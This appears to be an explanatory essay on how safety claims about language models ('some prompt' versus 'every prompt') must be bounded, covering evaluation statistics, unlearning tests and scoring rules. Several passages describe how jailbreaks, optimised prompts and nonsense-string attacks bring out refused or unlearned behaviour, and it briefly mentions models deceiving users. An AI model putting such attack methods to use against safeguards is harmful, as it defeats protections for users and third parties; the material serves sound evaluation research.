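# Some Prompt or Every Prompt: What Safety Claims About AI Models Must Show

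## What do "some prompt" and "every prompt" claims say?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Companies, outside testers and regulators make safety claims about these models, for example that a model can help a novice write malware, that it cannot, that it has forgotten a set of private medical records, or that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. These claims describe what happens when somebody tries to get a behaviour out of the model, but they differ in how many of the possible attempts they cover. Some are true if even one attempt succeeds, while others are true only if every attempt fails, or only if every attempt succeeds, so testers need quite different evidence for the two kinds.

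A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a model with fixed parameters in the standard way, as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. To produce a reply, the software picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same input gives the same reply. If it draws each token at random according to the probabilities (sampling), the model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth.

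The prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the user's question and any instructions the developer has put before it. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes, refuses requests that violate the developer's safety policies. Other people with access to the model's weights can also fine-tune it, and can train it to stop refusing.

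Elicitation is any procedure for drawing a behaviour or a piece of knowledge out of a model. Examples include rewording a question, taking a hundred samples instead of one, giving the model a web browser, and fine-tuning it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the examples in the European Union's AI code of practice include prompt engineering, tools, fine-tuning, scaffolding (software that wraps the model and feeds its outputs back to it as inputs) and changes to test-time compute, the amount of computation the model may use to produce an answer.

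Some of these change the model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, points out that if "the model" means the weights, then prompts, scaffolds and tool results are just input, while fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model. If "the model" means the whole deployed product, a new prompt template or tool also produces a different system. Anyone who writes "the model cannot do X" is using one of these meanings, usually without saying which.

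### Two answers to one question

Let M be a model, E a set of elicitations and e one member of that set. Write B(M, e) for "applying e to M produces the behaviour". An existential claim is a claim that at least one elicitation in the set produces the behaviour:

∃e ∈ E: B(M, e)

The symbol ∃ reads "there exists". A universal claim is a claim about every elicitation in the set. The one that matters most for safety is that none of them produces the behaviour, where ∀ reads "for every" and ¬ reads "not":

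∀e ∈ E: ¬B(M, e)

The second formula is the negation of the first, because every elicitation in E fails exactly when it is false that some elicitation in E works. So a tester who reports danger claims that E contains an elicitation that works, and a tester who reports safety denies that same claim.

This holds only while E stays the same. If a tester tries ten prompts and all ten fail, that refutes the claim that one of those ten works, but not the claim that some prompt works, which covers a far larger set. This is one reason to state the limits of the set.

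Sampling also makes it less obvious what "works" means. One solution, Mahran's, is to treat the random seed, the number that fixes the sampler's draws, as part of the input. One prompt with two seeds is then two inputs, and a single lucky draw is a success. Another solution is to set a threshold, so that an elicitation works if it produces the behaviour with at least, say, 1 per cent probability. Many testers have adopted neither. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises the common practice of drawing one output per prompt because it rests on the assumption that each prompt either elicits harm or does not.

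"Some prompt" and "every prompt" claims need very different kinds of proof. Kang and Kim (2026) explain the difference using mathematical logic in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. Logicians call the statement that some input breaks a program Σ₁ (sigma-one) and the statement that no input does Π₁ (pi-one), provided a computer can always finish checking a given input, for example by running the program on it for a fixed number of steps. A single input that breaks the program proves the Σ₁ statement, and logicians call it a witness. For language models, a witness is a single elicitation that works, which proves an existential claim and refutes the opposite universal one. Proving the Π₁ statement requires an argument that covers every input.

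Kang and Kim also ask which of the two statements people in each field want to establish. Mathematicians want to know that a proof exists, which is Σ₁, and if their search fails they lose only the time they spent on it. Defenders of a computer system want to know that no exploit exists, which is Π₁. If they search and find no exploit, they keep relying on the system, and they suffer the harm if someone else searches better and finds one. A developer who releases a language model is in the same position as these defenders.

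### The word "any"

English blurs the distinction because "any" can express either kind of claim. In "If any prompt works, the model fails the test", the condition is existential, since one working prompt is enough to meet it. "The model does not comply under any prompt" is universal. Linguists have puzzled over this behaviour for decades. *Anyone for non scalarity* illustrates it with a man who, from where he stood, "could see any stragglers", meaning whichever stragglers there were, and one who "couldn't see any stragglers", meaning he could see none.

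Logic accounts for some of the confusion. The rule "if at least one prompt works, the model fails" is equivalent to "for every prompt, if that prompt works, the model fails":

(∃e B(M, e)) → Fail is the same as ∀e (B(M, e) → Fail)

The rule applies to every prompt, even though a single prompt is enough to trigger it, so a reader who takes "any" as universal is partly right.

Some sentences are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Suppose a company adopts this policy: "We will withhold the model if any prompt can unlock the recipe." Most people who test models would take this to mean that one such prompt is enough. But "any" could also mean "every", as it does in "if any fool can pick this lock, buy another one". On that reading, the company withholds the model only if every prompt unlocks the recipe. If just one prompt in a million does, the policy requires the company to withhold the model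 on the first reading but not on the second. Writing "at least one prompt" or "every prompt" is clumsier but avoids this ambiguity.

### One success against many failures

The classic statement of the asymmetry is in Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Observers can never verify a universal sentence such as "all ravens are black", because nobody can search the whole world for exceptions, but a single white raven would refute it. That raven would also verify the sentence's negation, "there exists a raven which is not black", which no amount of fruitless searching can refute. Popper called both universal and existential sentences "unilaterally decidable", and he based his doctrine of falsification on this asymmetry. Under that doctrine, a theory counts as scientific only if some possible observation would refute it.

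Popper also remarked that laws of nature resemble prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine." The claim "no prompt gets this model to write working malware" has the same form. Popper added that the logic of "some" and "every" claims is itself symmetric. The asymmetry between them comes from testing them against single cases, such as a run of a language model on a prompt.

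Popper's laws range over unlimited space and time, whereas a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length can receive only finitely many prompts. There are still too many to test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) considered a much easier case, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts that are just ten tokens long.

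Programmers still repeat the corollary Dijkstra drew from this, that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...". Taken literally, that is too strong, because a function with a small finite set of inputs can be tested on every one of them, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes. More exactly, Kang and Kim state that a finite list of passed checks covers all cases only if the tester knows the list is complete. A tester can easily know this for ten fixed questions, but not for everything a user might type.

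Prompts that nobody will ever send still matter because the developer cannot tell in advance which ones those are. Dijkstra made the same argument about the multiplier, which will perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, though its users do not know beforehand which ones. The problem is worse for a language model because some users deliberately look for prompts that make the model fail.

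A better search method does not remove the asymmetry either. Kang and Kim prove that, for problems that no algorithm can decide in general, a search with a fixed budget will wrongly conclude from its failures that no witness exists in infinitely many cases, however good the statistical model that proposes the candidates. They concede that this theorem does not strictly apply to a real machine, because its memory is finite. But they also observe that a run of failures looks the same whether no witness exists or the next candidate is one, and this is true of real machines too.

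Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply the point to AI. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, so evaluations give a lower bound on its abilities. They give no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best the model can do, and further training or better scaffolding may let the model succeed at a task it failed. Two years later, Mahran called this a commonplace. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as an open research problem how to infer efficiently that a model has rare or suppressed capabilities that are hard to elicit in a laboratory.

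In practice, the asymmetry is less sharp. An output is a witness only if it has been checked correctly, and a grader may mistake a plausible-looking recipe for a working one. Even a real witness shows only what the model did in one context, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that nobody can be sure how far an ability carries over to other contexts. Failed attempts to find a witness also provide some evidence. Popper urged anyone who proposes a solution to try as hard as possible to overthrow it, and a safety claim that has withstood months of determined attack deserves more trust than one that has withstood ten prompts written with little effort, though quantifying the difference requires statistical assumptions.

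### How often, rather than whether

Deception fits neither form well. "This model can deceive" is true of almost any capable model, since a user can ask it to play a liar. "This model does not deceive under any prompt" is false for the same reason. People who rely on a model mostly want to know how often it deceives them in ordinary use. The answer is a rate claim, a claim about how often a behaviour occurs over a stated distribution of inputs. If D is that distribution and x an input drawn from it, the rate is

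r = Pr[B(M, x)], with x ~ D

Rate claims suit propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines these as a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, such as stereotyping or sycophancy. On this account, more of a capability consistently helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. A model that avoids every risk may do as badly as a reckless one. Researchers usually report propensities as aggregate rates over a collection of prompts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that such a rate changes with the mix of situations in the collection, and they prefer to estimate where a model sits on a scale that does not depend on the mix. This is a good objection to any rate reported without its prompt distribution. For example, the claim that a model deceives users 2 per cent of the time means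 little unless the reader knows which users were included and what they were doing.

A single example does not settle a rate claim. One lie shows that the rate is above zero, provided its prompt belongs to D, but not whether the rate is one in ten or one in ten million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* notes that many safety evaluations need extreme, unrealistic contexts to bring out misaligned behaviour. Those evaluations can support an existential claim, but they don't establish the rate in ordinary use. Random sampling from D can show that a rate is low or high, within a margin of error. Even a low rate can mean frequent misbehaviour, since a model that misbehaves in one conversation in a million, and holds ten million a day, misbehaves about ten times a day. The result also holds only for D, and an attacker does not draw prompts from D and can repeatedly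 send one that works.

### Four kinds of test

The choice between "some" and "every" comes up in four common kinds of test. In dangerous-capability evaluations, testers check whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Unlearning is a procedure for removing particular material from a trained model, and testers check afterward whether the material is gone. In refusal tests, they send requests that the model should turn down, and in knowledge audits, they check whether it contains a given fact.

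*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) sorts harmful requests by whether a model refuses every wording tried, complies with every wording, or refuses some and complies with others. The choice between "some prompt" and "every prompt" matters only for the mixed group, because in the other two groups all the wordings tried give the same result.

For capability, unlearning and refusal, the two claims in the table below contradict each other, so exactly one is true of a given model and elicitation set. For knowledge, both can be true. A lenient auditor counts the model as knowing a fact if some prompt elicits it, while a strict auditor requires every fair wording to elicit it. A model that answers one fair wording correctly but misses another therefore passes only the lenient audit. To show that the model does not know the fact, the auditor again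 needs every elicitation to fail.

| Kind of test | Claim that one witness settles | Claim about every elicitation in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | At least one elicitation gets the model to do the harmful task. | Every elicitation fails: the model cannot do the task. |
| Unlearning | At least one elicitation brings the removed material back. | Every elicitation fails: the material is gone. |
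| Refusal | At least one elicitation gets the model to comply with the request. | Every elicitation fails: the model never complies. |
| Knowledge | At least one elicitation draws out the correct fact. | Every elicitation succeeds: the model gives the fact however the question is worded. For "does not know", every elicitation fails. |

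## Why must the set of prompts be limited?

Suppose a tester gives a model a page of an unpublished novel and asks it to repeat the page word for word. If the model complies, as most assistants will, the claim "some prompt makes this model output the page" is true and "no prompt does" is false, even though the model never saw the novel in training. The same is true of a phone number, a recipe or any other text that fits into a prompt. The triviality problem is that if the elicitation set includes every possible prompt, almost every claim that some prompt produces a given output is true, and the matching claim that no prompt does is false, whatever the model has learned.

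Researchers who study memorisation met this problem early. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, criticise a definition on which a model has memorised a training text if an adversary can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. They object that the prompt could contain the whole text, so anyone could label any training text as memorised. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) notes that a model that obeys the prompt "repeat cat 1000 times" has not necessarily memorised the result.

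Claims that every prompt succeeds are also uninformative if the set of prompts is unlimited. Suppose an auditor counts a model as knowing the capital of France only if it answers "Paris" under every prompt. Every model that follows instructions will fail this test, because one of the prompts is "What is the capital of France? Reply with the name of a fish."

Sampling makes the problem worse. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) points out that a GPT-style model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero at every step. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, any text therefore has some chance of following any prompt, and "the model could output X" is true for every X.

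### Can a long enough prompt bring out anything?

A user who asks a model to repeat a text must already have that text. It would be more worrying if a prompt could, without spelling out a behaviour, bring it out in a model that developers have trained to avoid it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can make likely any behaviour that has a non-zero probability.

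They describe the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α, which safety training may have made tiny, is the share of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt s changes the shares. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one become

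α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

An attacker therefore wants a prompt that P₋ might well have written and P₊ would not. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the second ratio by more than β on average, however long the prompt already is. A small α then costs the attacker only a few extra sentences. The theorem guarantees a misaligning prompt with a length, in sentences, of

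(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/η + log 4)

where η is a tolerance for how near the model must come to the bad behaviour assumed of P₋.

For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With the values 18 and 5, the ill-behaved component starts at odds of about 1 to 66 million. A typical sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds by about 148, so four such sentences bring them to roughly 7 to 1 in favour of bad behaviour. If safety training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about one and a half more sentences.

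Besides non-zero probability, this proof requires the ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after every prompt and to remain easy to tell apart from the other component. These conditions are plausible for a general attitude, such as hostility to immigrants, which Wolf and colleagues tested. They are much less obviously met for a single fact or a technical skill, and a sentence that scores as harmful need not contain a recipe that works. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence of output.

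Real attackers cannot sample from P₋ either, because nobody can separate a model into its two components. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original, which began to misbehave after a few of them. This suggests that the mechanism is real, but exploiting it took a fine-tuned copy of the model as well as chat access. *Blink of an eye* (2025) uses a similar mixture to explain why one defence, flagging improbable text, works against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards). Text that shifts the odds towards the unaligned component is improbable under the aligned one.

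*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the engineering study of how inputs steer a system such as an autopilot, to prompting. It defines the reachable set of a starting text as every output that some added prompt can make the model produce. It excludes the case where the user writes the output into the text, though the definition still lets the prompt mention it. A model is "k-ε controllable" on a collection of starting texts and target outputs if prompts of at most k tokens can produce all but at most a fraction ε of the targets.

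Researchers put up to ten optimised tokens in front of passages from Wikipedia and tried to make three models from the Falcon and Llama families produce a chosen next token. They could get the token that actually came next in the passage more than 97 per cent of the time, and the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest at least 85 per cent of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, they succeeded 46 per cent of the time with Falcon-7b. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the model's first choice after four added tokens or fewer.

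These are lower bounds, since a better search might reach more targets, but they concern one token at a time, and a page of working instructions is a much harder target. Bhargava and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, gives a condition under which no prompt of k tokens can steer a self-attention layer, the part of the model where tokens exchange information, to a given output. This is a proved universal claim, but it is limited to prompts of a given length and to a single layer, and the condition becomes harder to meet as k grows.

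Later experiments make prompting look much weaker. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for stories at a requested level of formality and gave them feedback for up to five turns. None of the models could cover the whole range without examples in the request, but two could with five examples. The researchers had checked by hand that some input did reach the requested levels, so the existential claim was true even where ordinary requests failed.

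This does not contradict Bhargava and colleagues, because the two teams searched different sets of prompts. Bhargava and colleagues used an optimiser to search arbitrary strings for any that produced a single token. Cheng and colleagues filled in a fixed template and sought a whole story with a particular property, from at least 90 per cent of starting conversations. They warn that their guarantees do not carry over to another distribution of inputs.

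Other existence proofs are even further from ordinary use. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. They built it by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, and the user must supply the method by encoding a program for the function in the prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for almost every setting of the weights, a transformer of the common design can produce almost any output from some input. Their inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. The attacker may choose numbers that correspond to no token, and the theorem does not cover prompts made of tokens. Using embeddings chosen this way, they got GPT-2, released in 2019, to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article.

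### Content: how much of the answer the prompt supplies

Schwarzschild and colleagues deal with the repeated novel by counting tokens. For a text y, let x* be the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly y under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio divides one length by the other:

ACR = |y| / |x*|

They count a training text as memorised if the ratio is above 1, meaning the prompt is shorter than the text it produces. If a prompt quotes a 30-token sentence after a four-token instruction to repeat it, the ratio is 30/34, or about 0.88, so that prompt does not show memorisation. If six tokens of gibberish produce the same sentence, the ratio is 5. Six tokens can hardly specify an arbitrary 30-token sentence, so most of it must have come from the model.

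Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They never found a prompt shorter than the target text when the target was one of 100 random strings or a news sentence published after the models' training, although longer optimised prompts could make the models produce such text. They did find shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations on a mid-sized Pythia model.

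The ratio does not suit every case. "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long output, and Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such prompts aside as a grey area. A one-token answer can never score above 1, because the prompt also has at least one token, so the measure suits passages better than dates of birth. For short facts, an auditor can forbid prompts that contain the answer and, where software has optimised the prompt, run the same search on facts the model cannot know. A search may also fail to find the shortest prompt, so a ratio below 1 does not prove that the text is absent.

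A content limit has to describe a kind of prompt, since a list of forbidden prompts would never be complete. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that if one adversarial prompt exists, there are infinitely many, because an attacker can always put a harmless request about the weather before the adversarial prompt and tell the model to ignore that request. The proof requires prompts of unlimited length. A real model accepts only finitely many prompts, but there are still too many to list.

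How strict the limit should be depends on the harm. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a repeat-after-me attack cannot reveal a secret the attacker does not have. But someone who wants to crash a drone may already know the exact flight path, and the harm is in getting the drone to follow it. Many jailbreaks fall between these cases because they force the reply to begin with words like "Sure, the answer is" and the model supplies the rest. For these, a tester should check how much of the rest was in the prompt.

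### Access: what the user can do to the model

A chat user can send messages and read the replies. A programmer can use software to request hundreds of replies to the same prompt and keep the best. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do all of this without supervision, change any parameter, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output.

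Most of the attacks described above need more than chat access. Schwarzschild and colleagues found their short prompts mainly with gradients, as did Bhargava and colleagues for prompts of four tokens or more. Jiang and Haghtalab bypassed tokens. A claim about chat users can therefore be true of a model that fails under each of these methods. But the claim may become false if someone with the weights finds and publishes a successful prompt made of ordinary tokens, because chat users can then paste it in.

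Fine-tuning also brings back the triviality problem. If a tester trains a model on a file that contains the secret and then asks for the secret, a correct answer is not evidence that the model already knew it. Testers can check for this by giving the same fine-tuning to a comparison model that never learned the material.

### Cost: time, money and skill

A prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab concede that the search may be intractable in the worst case, but this does little to reassure them, because attackers need to succeed only some of the time and the spread of jailbreaks suggests that computational limits rarely stop them. Anyone making a safety claim should therefore state how much search effort it covers.

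Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure how a model's weakness grows with the attacker's budget. For each prompt, they follow the likeliest continuations to a fixed depth, have a grader label the ends as harmful or safe, and add up the probability of the harmful ones. The score at a budget of q queries is the highest such sum among the prompts the attacker has tried so far. They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every plain request under greedy decoding, but their scores changed a great deal with the budget, as three of them show:

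| Model | Score for the plain request | Highest score over 18 jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |

Mistral-7B is by far the weakest of the three models against a user who just asks, but the strongest against one who tries all 18 templates. Both rankings are correct, but a buyer who sees only one may choose the wrong model.

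A count of queries doesn't measure the skill needed to find a prompt that works. Somebody had to invent those 18 templates, but now anyone can copy them. A limit on effort should therefore state whether it includes the work of discovering a prompt or only the work of using one that others have published. If it includes only the work of use, a claim can be true on the day of release and false a month later without any change to the model. The same question arises in law when deciding which means somebody is "reasonably likely" to use.

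### Probability: how likely an output must be to count

Almost any text has some chance of appearing, so a claim also needs a probability below which an output does not count. The same problem arises in theoretical work. An earlier proof showed that every meaningful state of a model is reachable in theory, but *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes that the probabilities may be negligible in practice. Cheng and colleagues define any outcome less likely than a threshold p as unreachable.

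A lower threshold takes more samples to test. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, a tester who sorts outputs into safe and unsafe needs 368 independent samples to be 95 per cent confident of having seen every outcome with a probability of at least 1 per cent, and 3,688 samples if the threshold is 0.1 per cent. If none of the samples is unsafe, the tester may conclude that the probability of an unsafe output is below the threshold for the distribution of prompts that the samples came from.

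A tester who uses only greedy decoding can miss even a large probability, as the plain-request score of Mistral-7B in the table above shows.

### A template for bounded claims

With all four limits in place, a universal safety claim takes this form:

For every e ∈ C with cost(e) ≤ B: P(X | e) ≤ ε

C is the set of allowed elicitations, limited by content and access. B, which stood for the behaviour in the previous section, is now a budget of time, money and skill. X is the unwanted behaviour, and ε is the claim's upper limit on its probability. The elicitation e is the whole procedure, so if it consists of drawing a hundred samples, P(X | e) is the probability that at least one of them shows X. This is a bounded universal claim, and its elicitation set is everything in C that can be done within B.

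Suppose a hospital has trained an assistant on its letters, one of which contains Anna Lind's eight-digit patient number. At her request, the hospital runs an unlearning procedure and announces that the assistant can no longer reveal the number. In full, the claim might be that for every attempt within two limits, the probability that the assistant outputs the number (X) is at most 1 in 10,000 (ε). The first limit is that prompts are written in ordinary language, entered through the chat window, and contain no part of the number (C). The second is that the attempt takes at most one day's work by a person who cannot program and at most 50 euros in fees (B).

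If the hospital drops the rule against prompts that contain the number, the claim becomes false, because the assistant will repeat a number it reads in the prompt. If C includes fine-tuning, the claim becomes stronger, and tests through the chat window are no longer enough to support it. The restriction to "ordinary language" also matters. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator from which an unlearning method had removed certain artistic styles. An automated attack using strings of broken, nearly meaningless words brought the styles back more often than the certified bounds allowed. The paper calls such prompts unrealistic, which is fair for a patient's curious neighbour but not for an attacker with software that can generate them.

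Raising B to a month of expert work and 50,000 euros allows automated searches and very many samples, so a day of failed attempts is weak evidence. With no budget limit, the claim fails for a trivial reason. Even if the assistant had never seen the letter, a user could request a random eight-digit number a hundred million times and would more likely than not get Anna Lind's among them, though the user wouldn't know which one was hers.

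A larger ε makes the claim weaker. If ε is 1 in 10, an elicitation that reveals the number 1 time in 20 doesn't count against the hospital's claim. If ε is zero, the claim is false for almost any model that samples its output. One in a billion is also too strict, because a random guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right. The hospital should set ε above the rate at which a comparison model produces the number by luck.

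Once ε is above zero, a single bad output no longer refutes the claim with certainty, because it might have been a rare accident. To establish a witness, the tester has to repeat the same elicitation and show that its success rate exceeds ε. This usually takes little work. If the true probability were at most 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting the number at least once in ten attempts would be at most about 1 in 1,000, so one correct number in ten attempts is already strong evidence against the hospital's claim.

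## How does the scoring rule reverse a result?

Even a limited set of prompts produces many results, which testers have to combine into a score before they can give a verdict. In an invented example, suppose the hospital now wants its assistant to forget 100 facts about patients and is choosing between two unlearning methods. The hospital asks the assistant for each fact in five forms, such as a direct question, a sentence to complete and a question in French. After method A, the assistant leaks the same 10 facts under every form. After method B, it leaks six facts under each form, but never the same fact under two forms.

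| Scoring rule | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average leak over the five forms | 10% | 6% | B |
| Facts that leak under at least one form | 10% | 30% | A |
| Facts that leak under all five forms | 10% | 0% | B |

The average-case score counts the answers that leak a fact. Out of 500 answers, 50 leak after method A and 30 after method B, so method B scores better. The worst-case score counts the facts that leak under at least one form of the question. Method A's 50 leaks involve only 10 facts, while method B's 30 leaks each involve a different fact, so method A scores better.

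The right rule depends on who will be asking. Someone who asks about one of these facts once, in a random form, has a 10 per cent chance of getting it after method A and a 6 per cent chance after method B. Trying all five forms leaves the chance at 10 per cent after method A but raises it to 30 per cent after method B. The "all five forms" rule gives method B a perfect score even though 30 facts can still be extracted, so it is a poor test of privacy. The rule makes more sense when the model is supposed to give the answer, for example when nurses need the correct dose of a drug however they word the question.

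If the hospital had tested only one form, method B would have won under all three rules. With two forms, method B already leaks 12 different facts, compared with 10 for method A.

### How small chances add up

Let p be the probability that one attempt produces the behaviour. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not alter the chances of another, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

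P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of seeing the output at least once is about 63 per cent. A user who asks a thousand times will therefore probably see an output that appears once in a thousand replies, but about 37 per cent of testers who make a thousand attempts will not see it.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the probability that all k attempts succeed as pᵏ, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A model that gets a task right 90 per cent of the time has only a 43 per cent chance of getting it right eight times in a row, but it is almost certain to get it right at least once. Researchers call the score for at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the score for success in all k attempts pass^k.

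### Lucky guesses

Worst-case scoring can also make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options is wrong 75 per cent of the time. Its chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent, in five independent tries, and about 94 per cent in ten. If the hospital used multiple-choice questions for all five forms, a method that had erased every fact would still appear to leak about 76 of the 100.

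The tester can correct the score for chance. If s is the raw score and c the score that guessing would produce, the corrected score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

This correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1, like the rescaling in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026). A raw score of 85 per cent over five tries becomes about 37 per cent. But the expected raw score from guessing is only 24 points below a perfect score, so the correction magnifies random error about fourfold. With 100 facts, a pure guesser's raw score typically differs from its expected value by about 4 points, and the corrected score by about 18.

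*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) suggests a stricter rule that requires consistent right answers over repeated tries. This would help, because a guesser has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting at least four out of five right. But for the hospital, the rule would miss all of method B's leaks, because each appears under only one form.

Free-text questions avoid most of the problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts a model as knowing a fact if it answers at least one paraphrase of the question correctly, on the grounds that a lucky guess is unlikely when the model can write anything. That is true if the answer is a patient number, but not if it is a blood group, because there are only a few to guess from. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A small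 model "solved" all of them when given 8,192 attempts at each. Random guessing among 30 equally likely answers has a 97 per cent chance of being right at least once in 100 tries.

When a model shows its working, testers can read it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for 25 school maths questions that a model had answered correctly in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. They found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the questions, so luck explained little of that result.

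Some testers instead try several prompts on a whole test and report the score of the best one. Chance raises this score much less, because a single prompt has to do well on all the questions. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. On 100 questions with two options each, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5 per cent on average, compared with 50 for a single guesser. Yauney and Mimno chose the best of up to 200 prompts for six small models on 16 tasks. Of the 255 results that beat ordinary guessing, 56 did not beat the best random guesser.

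### Prompts that succeed and fail together

The formula gives the wrong answer when attempts are not independent. Method A leaks 10 per cent of the facts under each form, so the formula predicts that 41 per cent will leak under at least one of the five forms. The true figure is 10 per cent, because every form brings out the same facts. For method B the formula predicts 27 per cent, slightly below the true 30, because no fact leaks under more than one form. In general, if five forms each leak 10 per cent of the facts, the average is 10 per cent but the worst-case score can be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, depending on how much the leaks overlap.

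Real prompts usually lie between independence and complete overlap. If a model never learned a fact, every wording of the question fails for the same reason. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap by changing the spelling, spacing or phrasing of benchmark questions without changing the right answers. In most of the open-weight models tested, these changes explained about half of the variation in whether an answer was right, and stable differences between questions explained the rest. Those differences would have explained none of the variation if the wordings had been independent, and all of it if they had been interchangeable. *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once, so the half attributed to wording includes some random variation between replies.

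Even when runs of one prompt are independent, the formula can give a wrong result if a tester uses an average over many tasks as p. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 27.5 per cent of its runs. If p were 0.275 for every task, it would pass about 92 per cent of the tasks at least once in eight runs, but it passed 44 per cent. It passed eight of the tasks every time and 25 of them never, so the average rate describes neither group.

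The remedy is to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, as Dragoi and colleagues do. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. One has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem on every try, while the other always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50 per cent in a single try, but in five tries the first model solves about 97 per cent of the problems at least once, while the second still solves only 50 per cent.

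### Unequal numbers of attempts

Adding a prompt to a test can turn a pass into a failure on the worst-case score, but not the reverse. A laboratory that tests more thoroughly will therefore tend to report a worse result. Suppose two laboratories test the same model, and each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a forbidden output. A laboratory that makes ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one such output, while one that makes 500 has about a 99 per cent chance. If they publish only "failed" or "did not fail", a reader may conclude that they tested different models.

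Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this mistake in a published comparison of two attacks on a model's safeguards, which reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The attack with the higher rate had 392 tries at each request, while the other had one. They point out that a request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

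A laboratory that has made many attempts can work out what a smaller test would have shown. If c of its N attempts succeeded, the estimated probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

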